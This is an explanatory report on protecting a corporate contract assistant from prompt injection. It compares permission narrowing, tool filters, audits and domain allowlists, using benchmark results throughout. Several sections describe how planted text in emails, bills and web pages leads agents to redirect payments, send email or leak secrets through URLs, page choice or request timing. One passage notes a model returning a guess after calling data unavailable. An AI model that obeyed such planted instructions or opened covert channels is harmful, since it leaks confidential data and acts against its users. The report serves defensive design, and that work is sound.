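Without `fetch_url` and `send_email`, the contract assistant is safe from attacks that depend on them. It is harder to say how much safer narrow permissions make agents in general, because most agents must keep some tools that an attacker could also use. To measure this, researchers plant instructions in simulated emails, files and web pages, give an agent ordinary tasks, and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

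### AgentDojo and its tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark behind much of the evidence. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with invented data and the tools to work on it. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases.

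The planted text sits where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent could fool the judge too. Code also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. The share of tasks it completes when nobody attacks is its benign utility, which shows how much a defence interferes with the user's tasks.

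A low attack success rate can mean that the model resisted the planted text or that it was too weak to carry out the attack. In 2024, the more capable models were often easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a way to check which explanation applies, by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user.

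AgentDojo's tool filter is a simple way to grant permissions for each request. The model reads the user's request and chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted text, so text planted in an email can't influence the choice. It can then use only those tools. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their emails, the model can read email but not send it.

Without a defence, a generic attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. With the tool filter, even Debenedetti and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded in only 7.5%. The filter worked well because many user tasks only required the agent to read data, while the attacker's goals usually required it to change or send something.

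### Tasks that need the attacker's tools

In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools the user's task needs are enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and an attacker can redirect the money by planting instructions in the bill. These cases could account for most of the attacks that succeeded despite the filter. If attacks succeeded in about half of these cases, roughly the rate without a defence, and in no others, the overall success rate would be about 8.5%, close to the 7.5% measured with the filter. This is only a rough check, since it doesn't count the actual failures.

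The filter also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. For example, when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list on a web page, whoever wrote the list determines which tools the agent needs. Debenedetti and colleagues describe another weakness, which their benchmark did not test. If an agent handles several tasks without clearing its context, an attacker can plant text telling it to wait until a later task provides the tool the attack needs.

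The contract assistant avoids most of these problems because every question needs the same two reading tools. If the company had kept `send_email` for forwarding answers, a per-request filter would have withheld it during ordinary questions. But the filter would have restored it for a forwarding request, when Calder's lines might still have been in the context.

The filter also doesn't help against false answers like the one about Calder's notice period. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes the agent recommend that hotel.

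### Limits on tools, arguments and order

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how much protection each further restriction adds. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads the user's request and the tool catalogue once and writes a plan that lists the permitted tools, fixes any arguments the request determines, and can require one step to come before another. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan.

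In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan allows only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains planted instructions to email an attacker, and in the original run the agent sent the email. The audit would have refused that call because the plan did not include the email tool.

Shavit applied the audit to published AgentDojo logs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. He used 21 tasks to develop the system and reported results on the other 76, averaged over three plans per task. He also recalculated the results of AgentDojo's own defences on those 76 tasks.

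| Defence | Kind of run | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Live | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking untrusted text | Live | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | Live | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection detector | Live | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | Live | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Tool allowlist from the plan | Replayed | 9.6% | About 60% |
| Allowlist and argument limits, with the user's own data free to read | Replayed | 4.3% | 49% to 61% |
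| Full audit, with ordering | Replayed | 2.0% | 42% to 49% |

For the replayed runs, the table counts an attack as successful if the audit misses the harmful step, which is the first malicious call that does more than read the user's own data. If the audit must instead catch the first malicious call of any kind, the attack success rate is 10.2% with the allowlist and 3.3% with the full audit. The utility ranges depend on whether a call that the audit only flags for review counts as a failure.

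Restricting which tools the assistant could use gave most of the protection. A tool allowlist alone cut attack success from 45.7% to about 10%. More elaborate checks cut it by a few more percentage points but interrupted many harmless tasks. Limits on the tools' arguments could give only partial protection, because 61% of the steps in the plans left the arguments open. A request often doesn't determine the arguments; for example, a buyer who asks about the Calder contract rarely gives its number.

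Shavit also had a second language model review the calls that the full audit refused or flagged. This reviewer received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the text that the tools had returned. It released 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones, an email search that could also have been part of the user's own task. The review recovered some of the lost work without raising attack success, although Shavit did not test attacks written to get its approval.

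### Replayed and live runs

The bottom three rows of the table come from replays. Shavit took the record of a finished run, found the first call that the attacker had induced, and checked whether the audit would have refused it. Replays can overstate protection because GPT-4o never actually had a call refused. In a live run, it might have responded to a refusal by trying another route to the attacker's goal, just as the models that Yang and colleagues tested turned to more powerful tools after temporary faults.

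These experiments can also understate usefulness. Shavit counted a harmless task as failed if the audit stopped a call, but a live agent might have finished the task another way.

The tool filter's figures come from live runs in which GPT-4o worked with the shorter list of tools. It completed slightly more tasks than it did without a defence, both when there was no attack and when there was one (56.1% against 51.0% under attack). These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the filter made the agent less useful. The injection detector stopped almost as many attacks, but with it the agent completed over a third fewer tasks when there was no attack. Shavit's audit figures measure something different from the tool filter's, so he does not claim that his audit beats it.

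### Exempting the web-page tool

One of Shavit's comparisons is directly relevant to `fetch_url`. He sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that change something or send data out, and one, `get_webpage`, that reads a web page.

Shavit first exempted the 44 reading tools from the audit, which let through many lookups that the audit had wrongly refused. Attack success at the harmful step stayed at 2.0% because the audit still checked any later call that sent or changed something. When he also exempted `get_webpage`, attack success rose to 5.8%. He attributes the rise to the tool's ability to send data out in the web address it requests.

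The rise of almost four percentage points is an average over four environments. Only the Slack environment lets the agent read web pages, and it supplies about one in six of the attacked runs on the 76 tasks. The overall rise therefore implies an increase of more than 20 points within Slack.

An administrator could easily make the same exemption, and AgenTRIM's default labels would probably have the same effect. But Shavit compared an audited web tool with an unaudited one, and the audit allowed the tool whenever the plan called for it. Removing the tool would also have stopped any attack that used it during a task that legitimately needed the web.

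### Instructions to the model and limits on the network

Lan and colleagues, who used planted web pages to make a small agent leak a secret in most runs, also compared defences. They put the instructions in the body of a page and ran the agent 30 times under each condition, again with Qwen2.5 7B.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which it leaked |
|---|---|---|
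| None | 100% | 100% |
| A standing order to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |

The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the domain allowlist blocked every request without making the model any harder to fool. Thirty runs would normally be too few to support a claim of perfect protection, but the allowlist applies a fixed rule, so it would also block any later request to the same server.

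An attacker may be able to use a server that is on the list. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside it, and they warn that real attackers can send data through a compromised website or a redirect on a trusted one. Data has left Copilot this way, relayed through Microsoft services. An attacker has fewer such routes when the agent has no web tool.

Filters that looked for secrets in the address also prevented every leak, but those results are harder to interpret. The agent tried to send the secret in only 23.3% of runs with a filter for words such as "password", and in none with a filter for random-looking strings, even though a check on a finished request should not change what the model attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings when the filter was active, but they do not explain how information about the filter could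 have reached the model.

The conditions favoured the attacker because, apart from the defences under test, the model's standing instructions covered little more than how to call tools. A stronger model or a more sophisticated attack might change the rates for the prompt-level defences, but it would not change the result for the allowlist as long as the attacker's server was not on it.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* tested seven other models, including Claude Opus 4, on 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before the user had authorised it. One way of selecting tools left the attacker's target tool visible in 25% of trials, and every model called it every time it was visible. A stricter method hid each dangerous tool until a trusted step, such as a confirmation by the user, had approved its use. Under this method, none of the seven models called the target tool,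 and they still completed every task that required a dangerous tool.

The identical 25% is probably due more to the experiment's design than to the models. Where the service allowed it, the test forced the model to choose one tool from a very short list, so a model that distrusted the instruction may have been unable to decline. The zero is easier to trust because nothing could call a hidden tool. But the protection failed when planted text could forge the approval, for instance by marking an email's recipient as confirmed.

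### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same wording against every defence, so a filter can do well by recognising that wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that were revised according to their results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a planted text, the researchers tried it on the defended agent, and Gemini revised it based on how often it had worked. Gemini had six rounds for each target and no information about which defence was in use.

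On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence. PIGuard, a filter that detects planted instructions, blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. Another filter, DataFilter, let 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adaptive ones succeed. Progent, which restricts tool calls instead of inspecting text, let 7.7% of the adaptive attacks succeed.

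Rewording a planted instruction can hide it from a filter, but it does not give the agent a tool it wasn't granted. Progent lowered benign utility by at most 7 percentage points, while PIGuard cut it by a quarter to a half on every model because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

Restricting actions is less dependable when a language model helps to enforce the restrictions during the task. DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan but also uses a model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's request, went from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

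Six rounds is a small number, so 7.7% is not an upper limit for Progent. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's internals succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Shavit did not test any attack designed to evade his audit, and the low rates he reports might not hold against one.

The way a user phrases a task also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that leave details to a document, and requests that let the document decide what to do. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases of the last kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. When a request is this open, the attacker can write the planted text as ordinary content, with nothing a filter would recognize as an instruction.

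Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% even for open requests, often because they gave the agent only reading tools. A buyer who asks the contract assistant for a notice period is making a precise request, while one who tells it to "do whatever the Calder contract requires this month" is making an open one. In both cases the assistant can only search and read, so the worst it can do is give a harmful answer.

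### Injection rates of current models

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B are much more vulnerable to these attacks than the best current models. Shavit piloted a live version of his test with GPT-5.2, using ten tasks, two attacker goals for each and the same planted text. The text reached the model in all 20 runs, and the model never followed it. He did not run the defended versions because no attack had succeeded without them. Ma and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defence.

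Those attacks were old and well known. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, uses more varied ones. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If attempts were independent, about 3% of the series would have succeeded, so the lower observed rate suggests that attempts tend to fail together. In the same comparison, 20.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

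OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the company's own test, resistance to indirect injection (attacks planted in documents and web pages) rose from 96.23% of attempts for the previous model to 99.79%. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and OpenAI had also trained the model against GPT-Red's attacks, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

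Some new models are less resistant. On Gray Swan's public tracker in December 2026, the chance of compromise across 15 attacks was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

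How often a model gives in to attacks also depends on where it works and what safeguards surround it. Opus 5 gave in to 3.7% of browser attacks without additional safeguards and 0% with them, while the smaller Sonnet 5 gave in to 0.93%, as The Decoder notes. Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* found in mid-2026 that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent, several of them over repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score on one test and Google published no results.

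Gray Swan ran a contest in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to break 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026).

### What narrowing adds to a resistant model

The chance that planted text does harm is roughly *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the agent follows the text and *q* is the chance that its permissions then let it carry out the attack. Better training lowers *p*, and narrower permissions lower *q*.

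On Shavit's 76 tasks, the tool filter cut attack success against GPT-4o from 45.7% to 6.5%, a factor of seven. If the same factor applied to a model against which 2.0% of series of 15 attacks succeed, the filter would lower that rate to about 0.3%. That is a drop of less than two percentage points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. Someone who judged narrowing only by the older experiments would therefore overestimate how much it helps with a resistant model.

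The factor itself might change with a stronger model. Attacks that succeed against a strong model may be those that most resemble the user's own task. These are more likely to use tools the task needs, so the tool filter would remove a smaller share of them. Ma and colleagues found low rates for Progent on open requests, which is some evidence against this, but they tested weaker models.

This doubt doesn't apply to an attack that depends on a tool the agent never has, because *q* is then zero. The company's gain then depends on how many planted texts the agent reads and how much harm a successful attack would do. Willison (2026) accepts that developers' training of their models has made attacks much harder. But even after about 6,000 attempts failed against an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, he advised against deploying a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage. Leaking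 a price to Calder would be irreversible, because the company can't make Calder forget it.

Suppose Calder sends the company 15 documents over a year, each with a different planted text, and the contract assistant still has its original four tools. If Gray Swan's rates carried over to contracts, the chance that at least one text worked would be about 2% with Opus 5 and 94% with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Some companies prefer an open model because they can run it on their own machines and keep confidential documents from an outside provider. Such a company has more to gain from removing `fetch_url` and `send_email` than one that uses the most resistant closed model.

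## What the assistant can no longer do without arbitrary URL access

Removing `fetch_url` makes the assistant less useful, because contracts often refer to outside information, such as a policy on a supplier's website or an interest rate set by a central bank. The company loses six functions.

| Lost function | Question from a buyer | What the assistant can still give |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a link cited in a document | What does the delivery policy linked in Norvale's clause 8 say about late pallets? | The text of clause 8 |
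| Checking a current price or law | How much interest would we owe Calder today on a late payment? | The formula in the contract, but not today's base rate |
| Verifying a quotation at its source | Does Calder's contract quote the safety standard correctly? | The quotation as Calder wrote it |
| Downloading an attachment | What are the fees in the price list that Norvale offers as a download? | The clause that refers to the list |
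| Loading a remote image | Where does the label go, according to the diagram on Norvale's website? | Any written description in the contract |
| Open-ended web research | Has any of our packaging suppliers recalled a product this year? | The names of the suppliers |

In each case the assistant can still answer part of the question, which is itself a risk. If Norvale's contract makes the online delivery policy part of the agreement, an answer based on clause 8 alone may look complete but be wrong.

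The assistant can still answer three of the five kinds of question the company found just as well, because the answers are in the stored documents. For some of these questions, the web would be a worse source. For example, Norvale's website might offer new customers sixty days' notice, while clause 14 of the company's own contract with Norvale requires ninety.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers a similar restriction as an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said that most users don't need it. In June OpenAI began extending it from business plans to personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, recommends it for people and organisations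 that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection against data theft by prompt injection.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Off |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can still analyse files the user uploads |
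| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so search results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Connected apps, personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
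| Memory, file uploads, sharing of conversations, use of conversations for training | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

A ChatGPT user in this mode loses much the same functions as the company's buyers but can still access cached pages. Someone who needs an attachment can download it in a browser and upload it by hand. OpenAI says it turns a feature off completely when it can't give strong, deterministic guarantees that data will stay safe.

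Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than another AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. He also quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who concedes that the mode removes some functionality but considers the trade worthwhile for people at elevated risk. OpenAI does not quantify this loss in its announcement or help page.

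OpenAI says data could still leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. Text planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong. Apps need the most attention in a managed workspace, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them there. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable apps they don't trust, or actions that write something an attacker might be able to see. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky, although the app can still supply the private data an attacker wants.

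### Web-page calls blocked in Shavit's study

Shavit's replayed runs give a rough idea of how often ordinary tasks need a web page. His full audit flagged 73 legitimate calls, including 12 web-page fetches and 32 lookups of the user's own data. Those 73 calls were 26.5% of all legitimate calls, so the total was about 275 and the flagged fetches were about 4% of it. Removing the fetch tool would also block any fetch that the audit's plan had allowed.

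Exempting web fetches made the audit less safe but allowed more harmless work. With lookups of the user's own data already exempt, exempting web fetches too reduced the share of harmless tasks containing a blocked call from 23.2% to 17.5%, or by about four tasks in 76. Researchers invented these tasks to test agents, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often a buyer needs the web.

### Answer quality with stored documents, cached pages and the live web

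For questions about a specific collection of files, access to the files matters far more than access to the web. Databricks' *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, which span nearly a century and 89,000 pages. Leading models answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access, even though the Treasury has published the bulletins. Agents that had the documents averaged 34.1%. The benchmark's headline results don't show how much web access would add once an agent has the files. Converting the documents into a well-structured form raised the agents' scores by a relative average of 16.1%, so better text extraction from PDFs may help the contract assistant more than web access would.

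Other internal systems can also fill gaps. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on 80 questions about an invented company. The model scored 60.0% with documents alone and 86.3% when it could also look up tasks and chat messages, none of which were on the web. On questions that needed at least two of these sources, the score rose from 40.6% to 84.4%. The company had only three short documents, so the percentages may not carry over to a store of 2,000 contracts. Still, a buyer's question about a disputed delivery might need the order system more than the supplier's website.

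The loss is large when the answer is recent and public. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which asks about recent news, turning off search lowered accuracy by 17 to 74.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on factual claims by 27.0 to 42.1 points. Opening the page also seems to matter. When open models answered sports questions from the short extracts in search results, 20.2% of the answers were out of date, compared with 2.1% when the models cited a page they had opened, though the 2.1% comes from only 48 answers.

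For more general questions, search makes much less difference. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gave three models factual questions that people had put to chatbots, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with an automated fact-checker. With search, GPT-5.4 went from 0.890 to 0.896 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916. Users had asked these questions between 2023 and 2025, so the models had probably learned many of the answers in training, but they could not have learned Norvale's latest price list that way. *OWE-Bench* (2026) offered web search to five models on 26 long engineering tasks and found no reliable difference on any single task, but the models seldom searched.

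An assistant can do research nearly as well with stored copies of web pages as with the live web if it has enough of them. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 89 research tasks, once with live pages and once with saved ones. The average score was 0.39 with live pages and 0.35 with saved ones. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 0.51 to 0.46, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.45 with live pages and 0.46 with saved ones. The archive held a median of roughly 10,000 to 111,000 pages per task, depending on the type of task. The test system also sent every query to a live search engine and dropped the results for which it had no copy, so it still had an outbound channel.

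Some web tools already answer from old copies. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked four vendors' services every 45 minutes for publicly available numbers that change within seconds or minutes, such as the length of a blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current, but OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. In a separate test on 90 frequently updated homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old. An eleven-hour delay rarely matters for a supplier's terms, though it could for an exchange rate. A company whose assistant relied on one of these slower tools would therefore lose less by switching to saved pages than it would if the tool always fetched the live page.

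### Saving linked pages in advance

If the company saves the web pages its contracts cite, the assistant can still answer many of the questions that used to require URL access. When an employee files a contract, a separate program without a language model finds the web addresses in it, opens each one and stores a dated copy with the contract. The assistant then reads the copy through `read_document`, under the same permissions as the contract.

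This is much safer than `fetch_url` because the program makes its requests before anyone asks a question and can't read any other contract. An address in Calder's PDF can contain only what Calder knew when it wrote the PDF. Calder still learns from the visit that someone has filed the contract. The program needs to run on a machine that can't reach the company's internal systems, because otherwise Calder could list an internal address and get a confidential page saved with its contract. The saved page may contain planted instructions, but an agent that follows them still has only the two reading tools.

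*Mind2Web 2* (2025) preserved the pages that AI agents cited in much the same way. An automated browser loaded each address once and saved the content, including PDFs. A few websites blocked automated visits, so the researchers built a tool that let a person open the page, pass the site's check for human visitors and replace the faulty copy. The company would need someone to do the same for blocked pages and those behind a supplier's login.

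A saved copy can contain more than a vendor's fetch tool would have read. Chen and colleagues found that the tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all missed text that a page adds by running a script. OpenAI's tool also rejected Word documents, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. A program that saves pages through a real browser can capture text added by scripts and store Word attachments as files.

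The date of the copy matters for contracts. If Norvale's contract adopts the delivery policy as it stood at signing, a copy from that day is better evidence than today's page. If it adopts the policy "as amended from time to time", the company has to refresh the copy and keep the old versions. How often outdated copies cause errors depends on the refresh rule. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared rules for reusing stored search results. At a 24-hour interval, stale results caused errors at rates from 0.1% to 14.9%, and the best rule still avoided 97% of new searches. Supplier policies probably change more slowly than the open web, so a monthly refresh might be enough for most of them.

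### Estimating the loss from a question log

The company can estimate what it loses without `fetch_url` by reviewing past questions. It could take a random sample of 1,000 from the time when the assistant still had the tool. Later questions would understate the loss, because buyers stop asking for things they know will fail. For each question, a reviewer would decide whether the stored documents contain the answer. If they don't, the reviewer would note which outside page was needed and whether the company could have saved it with the contract.

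The reviewer should judge the question itself and not whether the assistant opened a page, since agents often retrieve more than a request needs. In this invented log, 60 questions needed an outside page:

| Function | Needed an outside page | Page could have been saved | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited link | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Downloading an attachment | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Verifying a quotation | 8 | 7 | 1 |
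| Loading a remote image | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Checking a current price or law | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Open-ended research | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The share left unanswered is:

(60 − 45) / 1,000 = 1.5%

Without saved pages, 6% of questions would go unanswered. With them, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 0.9% to 2.5%, accounting only for sampling error. The estimate also assumes that saving always works. If it failed for one page in ten, another four or five questions would go unanswered, raising the share to about 2%.

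Eleven of the 15 remaining questions concern current facts or open-ended research, which no archive made at filing can cover. Buyers can still look these up themselves. At ten minutes each, all 15 would take staff two and a half hours per 1,000 questions. A simple count gives each question equal weight, but one mistaken answer about current law could cost more than all the others together. The reviewer should also mark the questions where a missing answer would be expensive.

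### How the assistant should report a missing source

A model that can't open a page may answer from memory instead. Bosse and colleagues saw o3 state that the data it needed was unavailable and then return a guess without doing any research. Some models report missing information much more reliably than others. Gupta and colleagues included 16 questions that their invented company's records could not answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite acknowledged this every time. The much smaller Llama 3.2 did so once without any documents, 12 times with documents and 11 times with all its tools. No model could have learned anything about an invented company, so the models had little reason to answer from memory. A question about today's base rate is harder, because the model may well remember an old rate.

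Models can also supply doubtful sources. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) asked six recent models to write from memory the web addresses that best matched 5,000 searches. Depending on the model, 38% to 61% of the addresses appeared in a list of 349 million pages that users had clicked. Some of the others may exist, but a buyer can't tell which by looking at them, so the assistant should never cite an address from memory.

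When a source is missing, the answer should give the buyer four things:

- what the stored documents say, with the clause number;
- which outside source is missing, and which clause refers to it;
- why it is missing, for example because nobody saved the page or the website blocked the attempt;
- which part of the answer depends on it.

For the question about late payment, the assistant could write: "Clause 9 sets interest at the central bank's base rate plus 4%. I cannot calculate the total because the current base rate is not in the document store and I cannot open websites. Clause 9 gives the bank's web address." The buyer can open the contract and follow the link there, so the model doesn't have to write an address.

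The program around the model should supply the reason, because otherwise the model has to guess that too. The program should also give the date of the last attempt to save the page, so that the buyer can judge whether to try the page again. When Chen and colleagues repaired pages that had returned errors, Anthropic's service kept describing them as broken for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours.

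A buyer may not know that a clause depends on an outside page. Whenever `read_document` returns a clause that links to a page with no saved copy, the program can add a note to the text the model reads and show the same note below the answer. Calder's planted lines might cause the model to ignore its note, but they can't remove the one the program shows the buyer.

### Users who turn to a less restricted tool

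A buyer who can't get an answer may paste the clause, or upload the whole contract, into a public chatbot that can browse the web. The company then loses control over who holds the text. If the buyer uploads Calder's PDF, the chatbot also receives the planted lines, and it may be able to send data out. It can't search the company's other 1,999 contracts, but it may have access to the buyer's earlier chats or connected email.

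None of the benchmarks measures how often this happens, because they score a model's answers, not what users do after a refusal. The switch can be easy. On personal and self-serve business accounts, OpenAI lets users turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat with two clicks, even if that chat contains a private file. In a managed workspace, the administrator assigns the restriction as part of a role, so an employee who wants to avoid it has to use another account or product.

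The company could ask buyers what they do when the assistant reports a missing source, and check its network logs for visits to public chatbots soon afterwards, though the logs usually wouldn't include what the buyer pasted. A precise message about the missing source should reduce the temptation to paste contract details into a chatbot. A buyer who knows that only the central bank's base rate is missing can look it up in a browser without revealing anything about the contract. Open-ended questions are riskier, because a buyer who asks a chatbot whether Norvale is a safe supplier will get a more useful answer by describing what the company buys from it.

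## Ways to restore part of the web access

In the invented question log, saving linked pages in advance left 15 of 1,000 questions unanswered, most of them about current facts or open-ended research. The agent could answer some of these with a web tool narrower than `fetch_url`. These tools differ mainly in how much control the agent has over which address the software requests. More control lets the agent read more pages, but it also lets an injected agent reveal more to Calder.

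### What the choice of a page can reveal

Liang and colleagues' test with four links showed that an agent can leak data just by choosing which permitted page to open. Suppose Calder publishes 1,000 pages, one for each price from one cent to ten dollars. If an injected agent can open any of them, Calder can learn the rival's unit price to the cent from a single request.

An agent that can choose freely among *N* permitted pages can signal up to log₂ *N* bits per request, so 1,000 pages allow about 10 bits. Over *m* requests, the limit is *m* × log₂ *N*. Only pages where the attacker can detect a request count towards *N*. Calder normally learns nothing when the agent opens a page on the central bank's website, however many pages that site has.

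The formula covers which page the agent opens, but not whether or when it opens one. If the agent is permitted only one page on Calder's site, the formula gives log₂ 1 = 0, yet the agent could still reveal whether the rival charges less than Calder by opening the page only if it does. *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about leaks through web tools, points out that the timing and number of requests can carry information even when the addresses can't. Software can prevent this by making every request before the model reads anything private.

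### Stored copies only

With stored copies, the agent requests a saved page by its number. The program checks that a copy exists and that the employee may open the contract it belongs to, then returns the text. If there is no copy, the program reports this and makes no live request. An ordinary cache, such as the one in Anthropic's web fetch tool, is less strict because the tool has to contact the website for any page it hasn't stored.

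ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also limits browsing to cached pages. Reading a copy sends nothing out, so an injected agent gains no outbound channel.

The company can cover some current facts in the same way. Every morning, a program without a language model could save a fixed list of public pages, such as the central bank's base rate and the laws on late payment. It would request the same addresses regardless of what buyers had asked, so the requests would reveal nothing about the contracts. If five of the seven questions about current prices or law needed one of these pages, the number of unanswered questions would fall from 15 to 10.

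### Addresses that the user typed

A tool limited to typed addresses would let a buyer paste the address of Norvale's current terms and ask how they differ from the contract. The check has three steps:

1. The program copies any web addresses from the buyer's message before it adds other text.
2. When the model requests a page, the program compares the address with those it copied.
3. It fetches the page only if the two match exactly.

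The program must take the addresses from the box where the buyer types. Willison (2025) warns in *Claude API* that applications often join untrusted text to the user's message before sending it to the model. If the program looked for addresses in the combined text, it would treat any address in Calder's PDF as if the buyer had typed it.

The buyer can also leak data by accident. An agent following injected instructions could write a web address containing the rival's price in its answer and suggest that the buyer paste that address into the next question. The program can block this by refusing any address that appeared in an earlier answer.

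A small leak remains if the agent decides which typed addresses to open. If the buyer types two addresses on Calder's site, the agent could open either one, both or neither, and that choice can convey up to two bits even if the order carries no information. The program can avoid this by fetching every typed address before the model opens any contract. The buyer loses little, because a buyer who types an address presumably wants the agent to read the page.

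### Addresses returned by a search tool

A search tool lets the agent find pages that the buyer doesn't know about. The agent writes a query, and the program records the addresses in the results. When the agent tries to open a page, the program checks the address against that record. The agent can then do open-ended research again, such as finding out whether a packaging supplier has recalled a product.

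The search provider receives the query, as it would with any outside search tool. The agent can also leak data through its choice of result, and showing ten results per page does not limit it to ten choices. If each of Calder's 1,000 price pages contained a distinctive word, an injected agent could search for the word on the page it wanted and then open that page. *N* is therefore the number of Calder's pages that the search engine can find.

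Anthropic's web fetch tool uses a broader version of this rule. According to documentation stored in June 2026, it accepts an address only if that address has already appeared in one of these places:

- a user's message;
- the result of a client-side tool, meaning one that the customer's own program runs;
- the results of an earlier web search or web fetch.

The tool refuses any other address the model writes, which Willison considers the most protective part of the rule.

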